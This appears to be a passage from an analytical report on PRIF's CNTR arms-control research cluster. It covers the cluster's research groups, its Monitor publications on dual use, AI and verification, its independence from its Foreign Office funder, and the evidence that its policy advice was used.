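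This is a practical problem for anyone who wants a career in both fields. In computer science, for example, a peer-reviewed conference paper can count as much as a journal article. PRIF's yearly performance figures for the security department include reports, policy briefs, blog posts, books, and articles in journals or edited volumes, but have no separate category for conference papers. In 2023 the department had a target of eleven blog posts and ten articles or chapters. A computer scientist could help meet these targets and still have few publications that would impress a university hiring committee. Most of PRIF's researchers have fixed-term contracts, so many will eventually need to impress such a committee.

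PRIF's response has been largely organisational. Reuter and Schreiner kept their university chairs, and Göttsche holds his in a physics department, so none of the three has to build a scientific career inside a political science institute. Göttsche's researchers can use a physics laboratory at Darmstadt with radiation sources and detectors, which PRIF could hardly provide. Two of the groups are headed jointly by a professor and a PRIF researcher. PRIF also narrows the gap by hiring people like Suckau, who has degrees in both engineering and political science. The groups work together on the yearly Monitor, and Reis became one of its three editors in 2025.

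This arrangement protects the professors better than the scientists PRIF employs directly, such as Reinhold. There are some signs that the institute values these scientists' work. Its publication highlights for 2025 include two articles in journals outside political science: one on undersea data cables by Reinhold, Reuter and two others in *Technological Forecasting and Social Change*, and one on investigating alleged biological attacks by Jakob and several co-authors in *Emerging Infectious Diseases*. But the list does not show whether PRIF has changed how it judges scientists when it decides on contracts.

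In its review of 2025, PRIF wrote that it was building on CNTR's successes to deepen cooperation between disciplines. It has also begun another project with Darmstadt's computer scientists, on using AI for crisis prevention.

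## The mission and how CNTR carries it out

According to PRIF, CNTR aims to investigate and scientifically assess the dangers of new weapons technology and of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and to recommend ways of strengthening arms control. PRIF says the cluster combines basic research with knowledge transfer, passing on results to politicians, diplomats and the public. When it launched the cluster's website, PRIF added that CNTR also aims to strengthen natural-science peace research structurally, make the expertise scattered across Hesse visible abroad, and set up permanent series of events.

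Neither statement mentions training researchers, which is a little surprising because the lack of younger specialists was one of the Council's main worries in 2019. Some training still takes place through the Darmstadt professorship and through doctoral projects in the group on biological and chemical weapons. In 2023 PRIF's international security department also took part in the Arms Control Negotiation Academy and was responsible for an EU consortium's online course on arms control, but this was the whole department's work, not just CNTR's.

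### The questions each group asks

The group on emerging disruptive technologies assesses the security, ethical and legal dangers a new technology could pose once armed forces use it. It also studies how inspectors could verify limits on such a technology, and how technology could make verification more reliable. Its topics include autonomous weapons, cyber operations, hypersonic missiles, nanotechnology, human enhancement, military AI and quantum computers. Some armed forces already have hypersonic missiles, but military quantum computers may be decades away, so the group has to assess some technologies long before anyone can use them in war.

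The group on biological and chemical weapons works on existing bans that nearly all states accept. It asks what happens to a ban when a state breaks it or falsely accuses another state of doing so, and how governments could enforce it better. According to PRIF, the group also follows research in biology and chemistry for discoveries that could support the bans or help someone make a weapon.

For its work on verification, the nuclear group simulates the nuclear fuel cycle and studies detectors for gamma rays, neutrons, muons and antineutrinos, according to TU Darmstadt. Its nuSENTRY project responds to plans for small modular reactors and for nuclear-powered submarines in states without nuclear weapons, both of which could make it harder to keep track of nuclear material. The project aims to detect antineutrinos, which no shielding can stop, so a reactor's operator cannot block the signal.

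### Why ceilings fail for software

Much of classic arms control consists of numerical ceilings. For example, the New START treaty, which expired in February 2026, allowed the United States and Russia 700 deployed long-range missiles and heavy bombers each. A ceiling like this works because missiles are large, expensive and slow to build. Satellites can photograph the silos, inspectors can count the missiles at bases, and a state that wanted 200 more would need factories and years of work.

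Suppose two states agreed to own no more than 100 drones that select their own targets. A program makes these drones autonomous, so an inspector who examines one from the outside can't tell whether the program or a human operator picks the target. A state could present 100 drones with the program and 5,000 without it, then copy the program to the rest after the inspectors left. Copying costs almost nothing, and satellites can't see it. Inspecting the code would not help much either, since the state could install a different version the next day.

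According to PRIF Blog's *Emerging Technologies* (2026), innovation cycles for drones have fallen from years to weeks, so a treaty that defined a particular kind of drone could be out of date before it entered into force.

PRIF writes that ceilings are difficult or virtually impossible to apply to all the technologies on the group's list. This seems too sweeping. Inspectors could count hypersonic missiles like any other missiles, so the main obstacle to a ceiling on them is more likely political.

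### From workshop to publication

In October 2023 CNTR held its first Tech Trend Lab, a workshop whose results it planned to use in the CNTR Monitor, according to PRIF's accounts for that year. The Monitor, the cluster's flagship publication, is free online and covers new developments in weapons technology and ways to control them. The first issue came out in November 2024.

CNTR also publishes fact sheets, which can come out faster. One from February 2024, by Lena Bühring and Markus Gräfe, explains quantum technology and its relevance to security. PRIF lists neither as a member of the cluster's groups, so CNTR apparently looks for outside authors when it lacks the expertise.

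The Monitor's chapters go through outside review. CNTR thanks Altmann and the microbiologist Kathryn Nixdorff for reviewing drafts of the first issue. The editors hope to reach politicians, officials, other researchers and the interested public.

### The 2024 issue on dual use

A dual-use technology has both civilian and military uses. The opening chapter of *Perspektiven auf Dual Use* (2024), the German edition of CNTR's first Monitor, explains why such technologies have become harder to control. During the Cold War, military research often produced new technology that civilian industry later adopted. Since the 1990s, the military has more often adopted civilian technology, especially in computing and telecommunications. Which goods are sensitive also changes over time. Western governments once restricted exports of computer processors that nobody worries about today, and they now try to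 keep the latest chip-making technology from China and Russia.

Governments mostly deal with dual-use goods through export controls. Groups of supplier states, such as the Wassenaar Arrangement for conventional arms, keep common lists of sensitive goods, but the lists are not legally binding and each government decides what to export and to whom. CNTR finds that loyalty to allies has often counted for more than arms control in these decisions.

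The treaties on biological and chemical weapons take another approach, which lawyers call the general purpose criterion. They define a forbidden weapon partly by what someone intends to do with it. A chemical can therefore be legal in a factory and illegal in a weapons programme, and the ban also covers substances that nobody has invented yet. The drawback is that someone has to judge intentions. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) has only a limited role in this, and the biological weapons treaty has no organisation of its own, so the member states largely interpret the criterion themselves.

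CNTR recommends adding objective criteria that would leave less room for interpretation without narrowing the bans. It calls this the most promising solution but also a difficult one. It is difficult because criteria precise enough to settle disputes can also help a state work out how to stay just outside them.

The chapter also covers research inside Germany, where the German Ethics Council recommended in 2014 a legally binding framework for research that others could easily misuse. The German Research Foundation and the national academy of sciences, the Leopoldina, preferred to let scientists regulate themselves, and their approach prevailed. CNTR stresses the responsibility of individual researchers too, but adds that technologies with serious consequences for security may need new institutions.

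The other chapters, which CNTR's *Perspectives on Dual Use* (2024) lists in English, cover particular technologies. Thomas Reinhold wrote about AI and semiconductors, Niklas Schörnig about drones, and Liska Suckau about 3D printing, which lets both industry and hobbyists make weapons parts. Kadri Reis wrote three of the seven chapters, all on biology. One examines viruses that scientists engineer to attack cancer cells. The same methods could help someone make a dangerous pathogen, and Reis recommends ways to manage this risk. Four members of the technologies group also compared the national security strategies of twelve countries and found both agreement and clear differences in how governments think about technology.

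The first issue has no chapter on nuclear weapons, presumably because the nuclear group had started only five months earlier. PRIF names nine authors, including the lawyer Thilo Marauhn, whose contribution is the clearest sign of the cluster's work on arms control law.

### The 2025 issue on AI and the 2026 issue on verification

The second Monitor, published in November 2025, covers AI in global security. Göttsche said in PRIF's press release that it focuses on technology already in use or close to it, rather than on the gloomy visions of fully automated war that often dominate the debate. Armed forces already use AI to find and select targets, plan missions and organise supplies. In chemistry and biology, AI helps researchers discover and produce new molecules and can carry out experiments on its own, which could make it easier to develop weapons. But inspectors could also use AI to search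 large amounts of data for signs that a state is breaking an agreement.

Speed is one of the issue's main concerns. Arms control tries to keep a crisis stable by slowing decisions and keeping the two sides in contact. According to PRIF Blog, which refers to the 2025 Monitor, AI has the opposite effect when it speeds up military decisions and identifies many more possible targets. Christian Reuter and Stefka Schmid wrote a chapter on the race between states to lead in AI, which is creating new dependencies, for instance on the resources needed to make chips.

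In its press release, PRIF promises recommendations for politicians, practitioners and scientists, but the release itself makes only the general point that AI needs new approaches to regulation. Concern about chemistry and biology has become more pressing since then. By November 2026, PRIF Blog was reporting that developers of the most advanced AI models had to build in safeguards against users who want to make chemical or biological weapons.

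AI is the main theme of only this issue, which also covers other subjects. PEASEC lists chapters on new reactor types, drones, made-to-order DNA, and mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of the molecules in all known living things).

The third Monitor, *Verification in an Era of Rapid Technological Change*, followed in November 2026. Few arms control treaties with formal verification remain, so CNTR examines how to gather reliable knowledge about dangerous activities both with and without a treaty. PRIF summarises the findings on four technologies:

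- **Satellites:** There are now many of them, and anyone can get hold of satellite images. This gives the public far more information, but it also creates new vulnerabilities and new problems for verification.
- **AI:** It can help inspectors to select and analyse data, provided that they can trust the system.
- **Quantum sensors:** They could allow measurements during inspections that used to be very difficult or much more expensive.
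- **Genetic attribution:** Scientists may be able to trace genetically modified material to its source and so find out where a biological threat came from.

The 2026 recommendations are more definite than those PRIF publicised a year earlier. Under them, Germany should support the development and introduction of new verification technologies in negotiations. It should also direct research funding at the step from basic research to practical use and try new sources of knowledge, such as information from civil society.

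### Independence from the Foreign Office

The Foreign Office pays for CNTR and is also one of the main recipients of its advice. The ministry might therefore ask for changes to a text, or the researchers might avoid certain subjects because they hope for another grant.

There is no sign of direct interference by the ministry. CNTR's *Legal*, the notice on the Monitor's website, gives the ministry no role in editing the publication. The Monitor's licence also lets anyone share the text unchanged, so the public can read the same analysis as the diplomats. However, a legal notice doesn't have to mention everyone who sees a draft. The terms of the grant would be better evidence, but PRIF's public descriptions of it give only its funder and length, not whether the ministry can propose topics or comment before publication.

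Work that criticises the government is another kind of evidence. In August 2023, eight months into the grant, Frank Kuhn published an article on PRIF's blog about Arrow 3, an Israeli missile defence system that Germany was about to buy. The title called the purchase questionable, and PRIF lists the article among CNTR's publications. Kuhn does not seem to oppose new weapons on principle. The titles of two other articles he published that year suggest that the F-35A, a fighter Germany is buying to carry American nuclear bombs, makes NATO's nuclear sharing more credible.

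The Arrow 3 article shows that a CNTR researcher could publicly question a major government purchase and that PRIF was willing to promote the article. But this is only one example, and weapons purchases are the defence ministry's responsibility. Criticising a position that the Foreign Office itself defends in negotiations, for instance on autonomous weapons, would be a harder test for CNTR.

Two other cases come closer to this. In 2023 most of the security department's researchers worked on a study of Germany's arms control initiatives and why they succeeded or failed. Arms control is the Foreign Office's own field, but Greenpeace, which commissioned the study, had views of its own. PRIF's management also criticised the restructuring of the Foreign Office in its review of 2025, while the ministry was still funding the cluster. Both cases concern the institute or the department more than CNTR,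 but the same people run them.

A list of publications cannot show whether researchers censored themselves, and a ministry that tolerates criticism of one purchase can still influence which questions they take up. The permanent funding that PRIF has received since 2025 probably protects their independence more than any editorial rule, because it makes the core of the cluster less dependent on the Foreign Office's goodwill.

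CNTR also has a stake in some of its advice. The 2026 recommendation to spend more purposefully on verification research would benefit CNTR's field just as the ministry's grant is running out. The advice may still be right, but it deserves less weight than a recommendation from someone with nothing to gain.

### Evidence that the advice was used

PRIF's accounts for 2023 show that members of its security department advised the Foreign Office on the Biological Weapons Convention, the OPCW on chemical weapons, and the joint committee of the German Research Foundation and the Leopoldina on dual-use research. The Monitor discussed the joint committee's approach a year later. PRIF valued the department's policy advice at 67,717 euros in 2023, up from 56,765 euros in 2022. CNTR may have contributed to this increase, but PRIF does not report its share separately, and the department was already advising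 governments before the cluster existed.

The cluster also presents its work to people in security policy. In May 2025 four of its researchers discussed the first Monitor at the German Forum on Security Policy of the Federal Academy for Security Policy (BAKS), a government institution. According to BAKS's announcement, *From AI to 3D-Printing, Drones & Biotechnology* (2025), PRIF itself organised the online panel and provided the moderator. The panel gave the researchers a good opportunity to reach officials, but it is not evidence that any official acted on what they heard.

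A policy change would be much stronger evidence, for example a new German negotiating position that followed a CNTR recommendation. PRIF's accounts for 2023 record who received advice but not any decision that resulted from it. Such influence is hard to trace because the Foreign Office also gets advice from Hamburg and from government laboratories, and a diplomat who understands a technology better after a briefing has no reason to say so in public.

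There are also few negotiations in which Germany could use the advice. PRIF Blog describes arms control in 2026 as in a coma at best, with exceptions such as the work of the OPCW and the International Atomic Energy Agency. States are still interested in export controls, so CNTR's work on dual-use technology may be more likely to influence policy soon than its ideas for new treaties.
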